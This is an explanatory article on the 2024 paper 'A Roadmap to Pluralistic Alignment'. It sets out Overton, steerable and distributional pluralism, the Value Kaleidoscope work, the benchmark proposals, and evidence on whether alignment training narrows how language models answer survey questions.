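# A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment: Overton, Steerable and Distributional Pluralism

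## What problem does the paper address, and what had its authors built before?

Pluralistic alignment is the study of how one AI system can serve people whose values differ. Much of its vocabulary comes from *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a paper arguing for a direction of research. Taylor Sorensen and Yejin Choi wrote it with ten co-authors. Most of the group worked at the University of Washington, and the others at Stanford University and the Allen Institute for AI. They posted the paper in February 2024, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published it that July. They define three kinds of pluralistic model and three kinds of benchmark, and argue that the usual training methods may be making models less pluralistic. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, a doctoral dissertation that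 Choi supervised, Sorensen (2025) says the group coined the term "pluralistic alignment" but credits earlier researchers with starting work on the problem.

### Alignment training and the average rater

The paper deals mainly with large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Given some text, an LLM assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and it builds an answer by picking one piece after another. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of text, which produces a base model. A base model writes fluently but makes a poor assistant. It may well continue a question with more questions, because text on the web often follows that pattern.

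Alignment training, also called post-training, turns the base model into an aligned model, which follows instructions and behaves as its developers want. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), for example, the company pre-trained this commercial model on general data, then post-trained it on various tasks, software tool use and demonstrations of correct refusals.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common method of alignment training. People rate an LLM's answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, then adjust the LLM so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings.

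The problem arises when raters disagree. Suppose 100 people compare two replies to a user who has caught a friend shoplifting. Sixty prefer the reply that urges the user to report the theft, and forty prefer the reply that urges loyalty. A standard reward model gives each reply one score, regardless of who is judging, so it scores the majority's reply higher. The forty dissenters only narrow the gap between the two scores. RLHF then pushes the LLM towards the majority's reply for every user, including those who would have agreed with the forty.

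Sorensen and colleagues write that current methods fit models to an "average" preference and treat human variation as noise. Some variation is noise, because raters misread questions or click the wrong box, and averaging is a sensible way to handle those errors. Their complaint is about questions on which careful people still differ, where the spread of answers is information about those people. Sorensen sees the same tendency in the field's datasets, whose makers usually try to minimize disagreement among raters.

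### Value pluralism, and five arguments for it

Value pluralism is the view in moral philosophy that there are several basic values, which do not reduce to one. Monism is the opposing view that there is only one. Suppose someone is deciding whether to lie to protect a friend's feelings. For a monist whose single value is happiness, honesty and friendship matter only as far as they produce happiness, so the person faces a hard calculation about which choice produces more of it. A pluralist thinks honesty and friendship each matter in their own right, so the person may lose something of value either way.

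Value pluralism is easy to confuse with political pluralism and relativism. Political pluralism holds that diversity benefits a democratic society and that power should be spread among different groups. This is a claim about institutions, and a value monist could accept it. Relativism holds that no moral system is more correct than any other. A value pluralist can reject relativism and consistently hold that honesty and friendship are real values but cruelty is not.

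Pluralism in philosophy is only loosely connected to pluralism in AI engineering. The shoplifting example is about disagreement between people, while the white lie is about a conflict of values that one person can feel alone. A monist might still want an AI system that handles disagreement well, because its users disagree. The 2024 paper draws on both ideas, but its case for pluralism does not depend on monism being false.

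That case has five parts. The most practical is customization. People will want to adapt AI systems within the limits developers set, so someone has to know which values they may choose from and how well a model follows their choice. The technical argument is that disagreement is usable data, and that modeling different views separately may make it easier to trace a system's decision to its source. The argument about evaluation is that developers now build general-purpose systems for very different users and tasks but optimize them for a single objective, and one overall score shows little about where such a system is strong and which users it serves poorly.

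The other two arguments are moral and political. Sorensen and colleagues point out that many modern societies consider accepting competing values good in itself, citing thinkers from Alexis de Tocqueville to Isaiah Berlin and John Rawls. They contrast this with RLHF, which the philosopher John Tasioulas has called "preference-based utilitarianism". They also argue that AI systems should reflect and support human diversity, because exposure to varied ideas improves deliberation and because unfairness grows when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

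These arguments take up about a page in all, and some are stronger than others. A company could accept the first three for commercial reasons alone. The appeal to what modern societies value is weaker than it looks, because societies differ in how much pluralism they want. The authors don't say exactly whom or what a system should align to, and ask only that developers be clearer about it.

### Value Kaleidoscope

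Five of the twelve authors, including Sorensen and Choi, had already tried to make a model lay out conflicting values instead of averaging them. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presented a dataset called ValuePrism and a family of models called Kaleido. The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence published it in early 2024.

The situations came from Delphi, an earlier research system that passed moral judgment on whatever visitors typed in. The team kept 31,000 of 1.3 million entries, discarding those that did not describe an action or had nothing to do with morality, and reducing the number of sexual and toxic ones. They then asked GPT-4, an LLM from OpenAI, to list every value, right and duty that people might think relevant to each situation, "even if they sometimes oppose each other". Values here are goods or ideals people pursue, rights are claims people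 have against others, and duties are obligations people owe. For each item, GPT-4 also wrote a short explanation and marked whether the item supports the action, opposes it, or could go either way. This produced 218,000 items, about seven per situation, and cost $1,043.80.

The authors chose GPT-4 because human workers would have cost too much and because, in their experience, its lists covered more than their own, although theirs were more accurate. But GPT-4 has itself been through alignment training, which the authors suspect reduces the variety of human values that the dataset is meant to capture. They acknowledge that the data may reflect the values of majority groups.

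Kaleido is a much smaller model that the team trained on this data to do four things: generate a value, right or duty for a situation, judge its relevance, judge its valence (supports, opposes or either), and explain the connection. The full system works in steps:

1. It generates 100 candidate items for the situation.
2. It drops those whose relevance score falls below a threshold.
3. It drops near-duplicates, comparing both wording and meaning.
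4. It reports relevance and valence scores for what remains, typically about eight items.

For "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", the paper's example has Kaleido produce honesty, which opposes the lie, and the friend's well-being, which supports it. Economic well-being gets the label "not relevant". To get from such a list to an overall verdict on an action *a*, the authors add up the items *v*, each weighted by its relevance:

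*V*(*a*) = Σ *R*(*v* | *a*) × *V*(*v* | *a*)

*R*(*v* | *a*) is the item's relevance to the action, given as a probability. *V*(*v* | *a*) is the item's valence, given as a probability for each of Kaleido's three labels. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Item | Relevance | Supports | Opposes | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Friend's well-being | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
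| Sum of relevance × valence | | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.17 |

That is 42% of the total for the lie, 48% against and 10% either way. A user who does not care about honesty in this case can set its weight to zero, which raises support for the lie to 90%. Users can inspect this reasoning, which they can't do when a chatbot gives only a verdict.

Sorensen and colleagues expected a near tie like this one, where the result is evenly spread (high entropy), to mark a situation on which people disagree. They tested this on 1,367 moral scenarios that other researchers had already sorted into ambiguous and clear ones. They report that a single entropy cut-off, chosen to give the best result, sorted 81% of them correctly, where guessing would get about half. On a second collection, of controversial and uncontroversial norms, it sorted 70% correctly. They had not trained Kaleido to predict disagreement, so this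 is decent evidence that the conflicts it lists are related to real disagreements between people.

A strict pluralist will object to adding values such as honesty and friendship, because a sum puts them on one scale, and many pluralists deny that any such scale exists. The authors present the formula as an extension and say that the system's focus is modelling values, not passing judgment.

### What the human studies found

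The team had three crowdworkers check each item in a tenth of ValuePrism. All three approved 91% of the items, and the workers suggested a missing value, right or duty only 0.35% of the time. The test was lenient, though, because workers were asked whether an item was relevant, sensible and reasonable for someone to think, even if they disagreed with it.

In a second study, the team recruited 613 annotators, aiming for a mix of races, religions, sexual orientations and political views, and asked whether they agreed with each item and whether a perspective of their own was missing. Agreement fell to 81%. Reports of a missing perspective rose to 30%, although many of these said only "yes" or were similarly hard to use. Differences between demographic groups were not statistically significant after the team corrected for running 32 tests.

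The study found no sign that GPT-4's lists favour one American group over another, but that result has limits. Some groups, such as the two Muslim and two Middle Eastern participants, were too small for any test to find a difference. Averages over many items can also hide sharp splits on single ones. On sheltering a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851, 16 of 17 liberals but only 7 of 17 conservatives agreed that a duty to protect life applied, though the authors picked this out as one of the widest gaps and some such gaps will arise by chance. Most importantly, every annotator lived in the United States, so the study could not test whether the lists favour Americans.

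The team then compared Kaleido with its teacher, GPT-4, on 200 situations. Raters preferred the lists from the largest Kaleido, which has 11 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), in 58.3% of comparisons overall and 71.1% on coverage. Length explains part of this, since those lists averaged 8.3 items and GPT-4's averaged 7.0. When the team set a mid-sized Kaleido to produce about 11 items, its coverage score rose from 65.1% to 86.1%. With five items, the score fell to 27.4%. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because the smallest Kaleido wrote lists of 8.5 items and won only 32% of comparisons overall. These results suggest that a small specialized model roughly matched GPT-4 at this task and perhaps beat it slightly.

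Kaleido's relevance scores correlate only weakly with human judgments. The team collected 18 human judgments on each of about 700 items and compared the share of people who called an item relevant with Kaleido's score. The correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.31 across the five model sizes, so the scores account for less than a tenth of the variation in human judgments. One reason is that Kaleido learned to predict what GPT-4 would list, not what people find relevant. Another may be that people called most items relevant, which left little variation to predict. The formula above uses relevance as its weight, so its verdicts deserve caution.

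The opposite danger to averaging is that a system that generates considerations on every side can produce a respectable reason for something indefensible, which critics of journalism call false balance. The authors wrote 20 test situations, ten plainly good and ten plainly bad, and Kaleido generated no considerations in favour of the bad ones or against the good ones. They rightly call this limited evidence, since the wording of several bad situations already makes clear that the act is wrong, such as "Killing someone without cause" and "Lying to someone just to hurt them". Kaleido did less well on less extreme cases. Among ten randomly chosen outputs printed in the paper, it lists compassion and gratitude as reasons to high-five someone because their dog has died.

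Sorensen later named two further limits: the values are mostly phrases of a few words, and many of the situations are moral dilemmas, which make up a small part of what people ask a chatbot. Kaleido also leaves open what a general-purpose assistant should do with a list of conflicting values. A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment takes up that question and proposes datasets like ValuePrism as one way to check whether a model's answer covers the reasonable views.

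## What are the three kinds of pluralistic model and the three kinds of benchmark?

A model facing a contested question can give every defensible answer, take the side its user asks for, or vary its answers in proportion to how many people hold each one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines these behaviours as Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. Its first posted version illustrates them with the question of whether governments may moderate the social media content that the public sees. The three answers in the example are that moderation is unacceptable because it endangers liberty, that it is acceptable against terrorism and threats, and that it is acceptable for content that endangers the government's sovereignty.

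### Overton pluralism

An Overton-pluralistic model puts all three answers into one reply. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues extend it to any query *x*:

- An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it.
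- An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions, for example for safety.
- The Overton window *W*(*x*) is the set of all reasonable answers to *x*.
- A model *M* is Overton-pluralistic if it outputs the whole window and nothing else: *M*(*x*) = *W*(*x*).

The "or" in the definition of a reasonable answer means that a false answer could qualify on popularity alone. If a fifth of a country believed, against the evidence, that vaccines cause autism, that belief could enter the window, since nothing in the definitions excludes an answer that contradicts a correct one. The authors could reply that they had in mind queries with no single established answer, or that a top-down restriction would remove the error. Either way, someone has to decide which questions are settled, and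 the people who believe the error will dispute that decision.

To find the window in practice, the authors suggest surveying people, grouping similar answers, and then polling again on which ones are reasonable, with a minimum level of support. A tester can then compare the window with the answers in a model's reply. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, split this comparison into two scores:

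Coverage = answers in both the reply and the window ÷ answers in the window

Validity = answers in both the reply and the window ÷ answers in the reply

If a reply on moderation gives the liberty and terrorism answers plus two that nobody supports, its coverage is 2/3 and its validity is 2/4. Both scores are needed because a model can raise its coverage just by listing more views.

Sorensen and colleagues see advice as the main use for Overton pluralism, since a chatbot that confidently gives one opinion can sway the person asking. They also suggest using it to show several routes to a mathematical proof and to help people check an AI system's work. It suits only questions that can take a long answer.

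The authors mainly worry about false balance. They propose stating how much support each answer has, which their sample reply already does roughly, with "many", "others" and "a few". Research on journalism suggests that this works only some of the time. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave every participant a count of the experts on each side of an issue. Participants who also read one comment from each side perceived less agreement among the experts than those who saw only the counts, and were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one.

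Imundo (2021), working with the psychologist David Rapp, got a more encouraging result in three experiments on climate change. Reading contrarian views lowered people's estimates of the scientific consensus, even when the consensus view appeared alongside. But estimates did not drop among people who then read a statement of where the weight of evidence lay. The two sets of experiments differ in topic and method, so it is hard to say why the remedy worked in only one of them. A plain sentence after the arguments may work better than a table of numbers beside them. The remedy also requires an LLM to estimate how much support each answer has, and Sorensen and colleagues concede that current models are poor at expressing certainty.

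Ordinary chat models don't seem especially prone to false balance on settled science. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested three small open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution. None drifted towards false balance when users voiced doubt, though one became worse at rebutting vaccine myths. This is mildly reassuring about existing models, but training a model to present every view could still introduce the problem.

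### Steerable pluralism

A steerable model can answer from a single perspective when a user doesn't want a survey of opinion. For example, it can supply the case against moderation to someone drafting a speech for a civil liberties group. Sorensen and colleagues start with a set *A* of attributes, which can be values, schools of thought or groups of people. A model is steerably pluralistic with respect to *A* if, for any query *x* and any attribute *a* in *A*, its response *M*(*x*, *a*) faithfully reflects *a*. In the moderation example, a model steered toward freedom rejects moderation, and the same model steered toward security accepts it as a measure against terrorism.

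A response is faithful if it "is consistent with, or follows from" the attribute, but these are very different standards. A model could meet the first by always replying "It depends on the content", which is consistent with freedom, security and almost any other value. The second is hard to meet because few values are specific enough to imply a definite answer. For example, caring about freedom does not by itself settle whether a government may remove a bomb-making video.

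A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment proposes measuring faithfulness with human judges, or with reward models trained for a particular attribute, such as the valence scores in the earlier Value Kaleidoscope work. It adds that the right measure depends on the attribute. An ethical theory may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma, but members of a population will still disagree, so a model steered to a population may need an Overton window for that population.

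Steering to a group carries a risk of stereotyping. Suppose 55% of a group supports moderation. By default a model gives the supportive answer 40% of the time, and when told to answer as a member of the group it gives that answer 90% of the time. It has responded to the instruction and moved in the right direction, but it now misrepresents the group more than before. Wu and Bodhwani propose a measure that catches this:

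Δ = *D*(default answers, group's answers) − *D*(steered answers, group's answers)

*D* is a distance between two sets of answer frequencies. Here Δ is 0.15 − 0.35 = −0.20, and the negative sign means steering made the match worse. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* also recommends testing models on questions where groups barely differ, because a faithful model should barely change its answers to them.

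Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that broad attributes can hide differences among the people they describe. They suggest testing attributes in combination, since the effect of being both young and religious may not be the sum of the two separate effects. They also concede that someone must choose which attributes to allow. They would disallow hate speech but give no general rule, and say this choice can be as arbitrary as deciding which answers are reasonable.

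The paper's main argument for steerability is that it allows customization, in tasks from writing assistance to mental health support. Many LLMs lean towards views typical of Americans who are male, White, liberal and wealthy. A model that no one can steer away from those views is of little use to people who don't share them.

### Distributional pluralism

A distributionally pluralistic model gives one answer at a time, and gives each answer as often as a chosen group of people does. Formally, for a reference population *G*, a query *x* and every answer *y*:

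*P*(*y* | *x*) from the model = *P*(*y* | *x*) from *G*

If 60% of a population opposes moderation, the model should oppose it in 60% of its replies. Researchers can test this by asking the model survey questions and comparing its answer frequencies with those of the respondents. Sorensen and colleagues urge them to compare whole distributions rather than averages, because very different groups can have the same average. On a five-point scale, a group split evenly between 1 and 5 averages 3, and so does a group that unanimously answers 3.

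Even a score that compares whole distributions can hide errors. In one of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, people split 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and a model splits 70%, 30% and 0%. Only a tenth of the probability is misplaced, yet the model never gives the answer that 10% of people hold. In another example, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group favour an option. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still matches the overall 50%.

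The obvious use of distributional pluralism is simulation. A researcher might test a survey on a model before paying human respondents, or model how opinions spread through a society. The definition is harder to apply to a general chatbot, because someone has to choose the population. For ChatGPT, this could be, for example, its users, the citizens of each user's country or everyone alive, and the paper leaves the choice open. For many open-ended queries, nobody has collected answer frequencies. Random variation is also a problem in settings such as customer support, where a company wants the same answer every time.

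A more serious limit is that a faithful copy of a population includes its prejudices. If most of the population holds a harmful view, the model will express that view most of the time. The authors suggest filtering out answers that fall outside a window of reasonableness. That is sensible, but a filtered model no longer matches the population, so it is not distributionally pluralistic in the strict sense.

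### Why one model cannot satisfy every definition at once

Sorensen and colleagues note that Overton and distributional pluralism may conflict. Suppose 60% of people answer the moderation question with "no" and 40% with "yes, against terrorism", and both answers are reasonable. A distributional model gives one of these answers at a time, at the same rates as the population, so each reply omits a reasonable answer and fails the Overton test. An Overton model always presents both answers. Nobody in the population gave that reply, so a distributional model should never produce it.

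This conflict can be partly avoided, because *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* also applies the term "Overton-pluralistic" to a set of responses. Ten replies from the distributional model would include both answers more than 99% of the time, but this doesn't help most users, who ask only once. A more practical solution is to let users or developers choose the behaviour, so that the same system gives a survey researcher single answers in proportion and gives someone seeking advice the full range.

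### Multi-objective benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. Sorensen and colleagues call most benchmarks monistic because they have a single objective. They propose three kinds that measure several things separately.

A multi-objective benchmark has a set of objectives *o*₁, …, *o*ₙ, each of which gives a model a score. One model is a Pareto improvement on another if it scores at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. Suppose three models have these scores for helpfulness and harmlessness:

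| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A is a Pareto improvement on C because it is more helpful and equally harmless. B is better than C on both measures. Neither A nor B is a Pareto improvement on the other, so they share the top of the leaderboard.

Anyone who needs a single winner can combine the scores into one number with what the authors call a commensurating function. With weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on harmlessness, A wins by 0.74 to 0.68. If the weights are swapped, B wins by 0.72 to 0.66. The authors accept such functions as long as the benchmark still reports every score, so that other people can apply their own weights.

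They concede that a benchmark with many objectives is expensive to run and may leave many models unbeaten. The choice of objectives also affects the result, since a poor model can remain unbeaten by being best on one minor objective. The multi-objective benchmark is the least novel of the three proposals. They note that developers commonly test LLMs on a range of measures, and the objectives need not involve human disagreement; they could be correctness and conciseness, for example.

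### Trade-off steerable benchmarks

In a multi-objective benchmark each model has one fixed set of scores. A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether a single model can move between different balances on request. It uses a set *F* of commensurating functions, and M_f is the model when steered to the function *f*. The authors suggest adding up how well the model does on each function when steered to it:

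Score = Σ f(M_f), summed over every *f* in *F*

The paper's illustration uses two functions, 0.8 × freedom + 0.2 × security and the same formula with the weights swapped. A model that ignores steering and always scores 0.7 on both values gets 0.7 on each function, for a total of 1.40. A second model scores 0.9 on freedom and 0.5 on security when steered to freedom, and the reverse when steered to security. When steered to the value each function favors, it gets 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82 on that function, for a total of 1.64.

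The sum works better than the paper's formal definition of steerability. Under Definition 16, a model is steerable to *F* if f(M_f) ≥ f(M_f′) for every *f* and *f*′ in *F*. Steering the model to a function must give at least as good a result on that function as steering it to any other. A model that ignores steering gets the same result either way, so it meets the definition as literally written.

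However, the sum rewards steering only where it raises the scores. A rigid model that always scored 0.85 on both values would total 1.70 and beat the flexible one. That is defensible because the benchmark is meant to measure ability as well as steerability, but the total alone doesn't show which of the two a model has. A tester could find out by steering each model to the wrong function. The flexible model's score would fall from 0.82 to 0.58, while the rigid model's would stay at 0.85.

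The authors knew of no standard benchmark of this kind for LLMs in 2024. They warn that such a benchmark should include the kinds of trade-off users will request, because success on one kind of trade-off may not carry over to another.

### Jury-pluralistic benchmarks

A jury-pluralistic benchmark scores responses by how a group of people would rate them. Each juror *j*ᵢ gives a response a number, and a welfare function *w* combines these numbers into one score. Unlike a standard reward model, the benchmark represents each rater separately, so the developer has to specify who is on the jury and how to weigh its members' interests.

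Sorensen and colleagues give a family of welfare functions with a setting α for inequality aversion:

*w* = [(1/*n*) Σ *j*ᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)) for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1

*w* = (*j*₁ × *j*₂ × … × *j*ₙ)^(1/*n*) for α = 1

At α = 0 this is the ordinary mean, so one juror's large gain can outweigh another's large loss. At α = 1 it is the geometric mean, which low scores pull down further. As α grows towards infinity, *w* approaches the lowest score, and only the unhappiest juror counts. Suppose three jurors rate two replies to the moderation question:

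| Reply | Juror scores | Mean (α = 0) | Geometric mean (α = 1) | Minimum (α = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong case against moderation | 9, 9, 1 | 6.33 | 4.33 | 1 |
| Compromise | 6, 6, 5 | 5.67 | 5.65 | 5 |

The first reply ranks higher by the mean, and the compromise ranks higher by the other two measures. For these scores the ranking flips at an α of about 0.4, so even a modest aversion to inequality changes which reply wins. Choosing α is a moral decision that the mathematics can't settle, and the advantage of the formula is that developers have to make that decision openly.

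The jury could be a representative sample of a country or deliberately give some people more weight. For example, an online community's moderation system could be judged by a jury of the under-represented users who get the most harassment. The paper also recommends juries for finding consensus, and cites a DeepMind model trained to write statements that people with differing opinions could accept.

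The main practical difficulty is that predicting each juror's ratings may take a great many examples. Grouping jurors, for instance by nationality, reduces the number needed but brings back some of the averaging that the jury was meant to avoid. Jurors' scores also may not be comparable, because one person's 9 may express no more enthusiasm than another's 6.

### Can values be traded off at all?

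Trade-off weights imply an exchange rate between values. With weights of 0.8 on freedom and 0.2 on security, losing 0.1 of freedom lowers the weighted score as much as losing 0.4 of security. The strict pluralist's objection to Kaleido's weighted sum therefore applies here too. Sorensen and colleagues concede that trade-off steerable and jury-pluralistic benchmarks both assume that values are commensurable, and that trade-off steerable benchmarks are incompatible with the view that values are incommensurable.

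In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh call two things incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. The usual argument that such cases exist uses Joseph Raz's example of choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Suppose neither seems better. If they were equal, a slightly improved legal career would have to be better than the musical one. To many people it still doesn't seem better, so the two original careers were not equal.

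A weighted sum can't reproduce that judgment, because it gives each model a single number, and two numbers are always either equal or ordered. Pareto comparison can, since raising model A's helpfulness from 0.9 to 0.91 produces a model that is a Pareto improvement on A but still not on B. A multi-objective benchmark that uses only Pareto comparison, without a commensurating function, therefore doesn't have to put helpfulness and harmlessness on one scale. This makes it the safest of the three benchmarks for a strict pluralist, though it often produces no winner.

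The objection is not decisive against the other two kinds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, value pluralism alone does not entail incommensurability, and some philosophers attribute apparent cases of it to vague language or our ignorance of the facts. Others, following Ruth Chang, think the two careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which a weighted sum cannot represent either. A user can also ask for 80% freedom and 20% security without believing that the two values share a scale. The weights may just be an instruction about what to do when the values conflict.

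## Does alignment training make models less representative of the range of human answers?

Sorensen and colleagues hypothesize in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that current alignment techniques "can reduce distributional pluralism w.r.t. the population of internet users". This means an aligned model may match the frequencies of internet users' answers less well than its base model does. The claim is modest because "can" requires only one clear case. It is more useful to know how often this happens, how large the effect is, and whether users lose anything by it.

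### The theoretical reason

A base model learns by predicting text, and its training loss is lowest when its probabilities equal the frequencies in that text. Suppose 60% of the texts that answer a question say "yes". A model that gives "yes" a probability of *q* has an average loss of

−0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*)

which is smallest at *q* = 0.6. RLHF has a different goal. If the reward model scores "yes" at 0.7 and "no" at 0.6, the expected reward is 0.7*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*), which keeps rising until *q* = 1. A slight preference among raters can therefore push a model most of the way to a single answer. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the base model, which limits the effect but gives no reason to stop at 60%.

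The argument is less exact than its algebra suggests. A base model matches the people who write about a question online, who may differ from internet users in general. Sorensen and colleagues add that overfitting, or hints in the wording of a text, can disturb the match. Instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, also complicates the argument because it uses the same prediction loss as the original training and so should also preserve frequencies. But those frequencies come from a much smaller set of examples, often written in one helpful style.

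### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Two earlier studies had reached similar conclusions. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on OpinionQA, a dataset it built from 1,498 questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans. It found that training on human feedback tended to make models less representative of the public. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the answers of political moderates, OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.792 and text-davinci-003 scored 0.705. AI21's two versions of one model hardly differed, at 0.810 and 0.804, so the effect seems to depend on how a company does the training.

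In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. When they asked an aligned Anthropic model whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. Among human respondents, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy. The team did not compare the model with its base version, so the result cannot show that alignment training caused the difference.

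### The 2024 experiment

Sorensen and colleagues ran that comparison. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon distance, which shows how far apart two sets of answer frequencies, *P* and *Q*, are. It uses the average of the two, *M*:

Distance = √[½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*)]

Jensen-Shannon distance, calculated with base-2 logarithms, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Suppose the public splits 60/40 on a question. A model that splits 50/50 is about 0.09 away, and a model that splits 95/5 in the same direction as the public is about 0.37 away.

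The team took base and aligned models from four families (LLaMA, LLaMA2, Gemma and GPT-3) and gave them 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and 120 personality items, such as "Make friends easily". For each question, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer letter. Base models don't reliably reply with a letter, so every prompt began with three sample questions and answers. The team picked the sample answers at random, repeated this five times and averaged the probabilities. They then compared the GlobalOpinionQA results with the answers of people in the United States, Japan and Germany, and the personality results with an international pool of 600,000 responses.

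The results for the American answers are below. The last three columns come from further checks in the paper's appendix.

| Base model → aligned model | Distance, base | Distance, aligned | Distance, base with shuffled labels | Entropy, base | Entropy, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Alpaca | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 1.38 | 1.15 |
| LLaMA → Tulu | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 1.38 | 0.67 |
| LLaMA2 7B → Chat | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
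| LLaMA2 13B → Chat | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 1.19 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 7B → instruction-tuned | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3 → GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 1.24 | 0.76 |

Every aligned model's answers were further from those of the American public than its base model's were, and the same was true for Japan and Germany. On the personality items, the GPT-3 pair was the only exception, with a distance of 0.60 for the older model and 0.44 for the newer, aligned one. A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment advises caution about this pair because OpenAI has not confirmed that the older model is the base of the newer one.

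The experiment tests the hypothesis only indirectly, because no nation's citizens are the same population as "internet users". It also includes Alpaca and Tulu, which had been through instruction tuning but not RLHF, and Tulu's answers moved almost as far from the public's as those of the models trained with RLHF.

### How much of the gap is just flatter answers?

A model can score well on this measure without any information about public opinion. In the 60/40 example, a 50/50 split is only 0.09 away. "A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" tests how much this matters by shuffling each model's probabilities among the answer options. Shuffling keeps the shape of a distribution but removes any link between the probabilities and what the answers mean.

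Gemma's base model with shuffled labels was 0.45 from the American answers, closer than the aligned Gemma with its labels intact (0.52). The shuffled base model was also closer for Tulu and both LLaMA2 models, but not for Alpaca or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The base models' flatter answers alone could therefore account for much of the gap between base and aligned models.

Shuffling also made the aligned models worse. It increased the distance by 0.09 for both versions of Gemma and by 0.14 for both versions of LLaMA2 13B. Alignment training may have left these models roughly as good as before at picking the popular answers, but made them put far too much probability on their first choice.

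Entropy measures this concentration. For answer probabilities *p*, it is −Σ *p* log *p*, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely. Americans' answers had an average entropy of 0.99. All the base models were above that, and all the aligned models except Alpaca were below it. Base models therefore do not match public opinion either, because they spread their answers too widely. Gemma's aligned version was closer to the public's entropy than its base version, but its answers were still farther from the public's overall, because the distance measure penalizes confident errors more than answers that are spread too widely.

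Concentration is not the whole explanation. GPT-3's entropy on the survey questions fell by more than a third, yet its distance from Americans' answers barely changed, so its narrower answers must have fallen on popular options more often. Its apparent improvement on the personality items is weak evidence, because the base model did better with its labels shuffled (a distance of 0.55) than with them intact (0.60).

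### Do answer probabilities measure opinions?

A more basic objection is that the probability a model gives to the letter "A" may have little to do with the opinion that "A" stands for. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large official survey of US households. Every model strongly favoured particular letters or positions, especially "A". When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, the base models gave each answer almost the same probability, whatever the question. For example, they were about as likely to report having given birth in the past year as not, although most people answer "no".

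This could explain why some models appear to represent some groups better than others, because a model that answers at random will look most similar to whichever group's answers are most evenly divided. The researchers found that pattern in the Pew and GlobalOpinionQA questions too. They also found that instruction tuning brought answers closer to the census among the largest models (above 70 billion parameters), which is the opposite of the 2024 result.

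A preference for the first option could affect the experiment in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, because randomizing the sample answers does not remove it. The shuffling test only partly rules this out, since shuffling would also reduce the accuracy of a model that favours early options if the public happened to favour them too.

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, found a different fault in relying on a model's answer probabilities. They asked five aligned models to represent groups such as Democrats and Republicans, and measured the error as total variation, the share of probability that would have to move for the model's distribution to match the group's. GPT-4's error was 0.55 when measured from its answer probabilities, worse than the 0.36 from treating all answers as equally likely. When they asked GPT-4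 to write out the percentages instead, its error fell to 0.23.

So answer probabilities can greatly understate the information a model has about public opinion. But this doesn't refute the hypothesis that alignment reduces distributional pluralism, which is defined by how often a model gives each answer. A model that can report a 60/40 split but always gives the majority answer still doesn't meet that definition.

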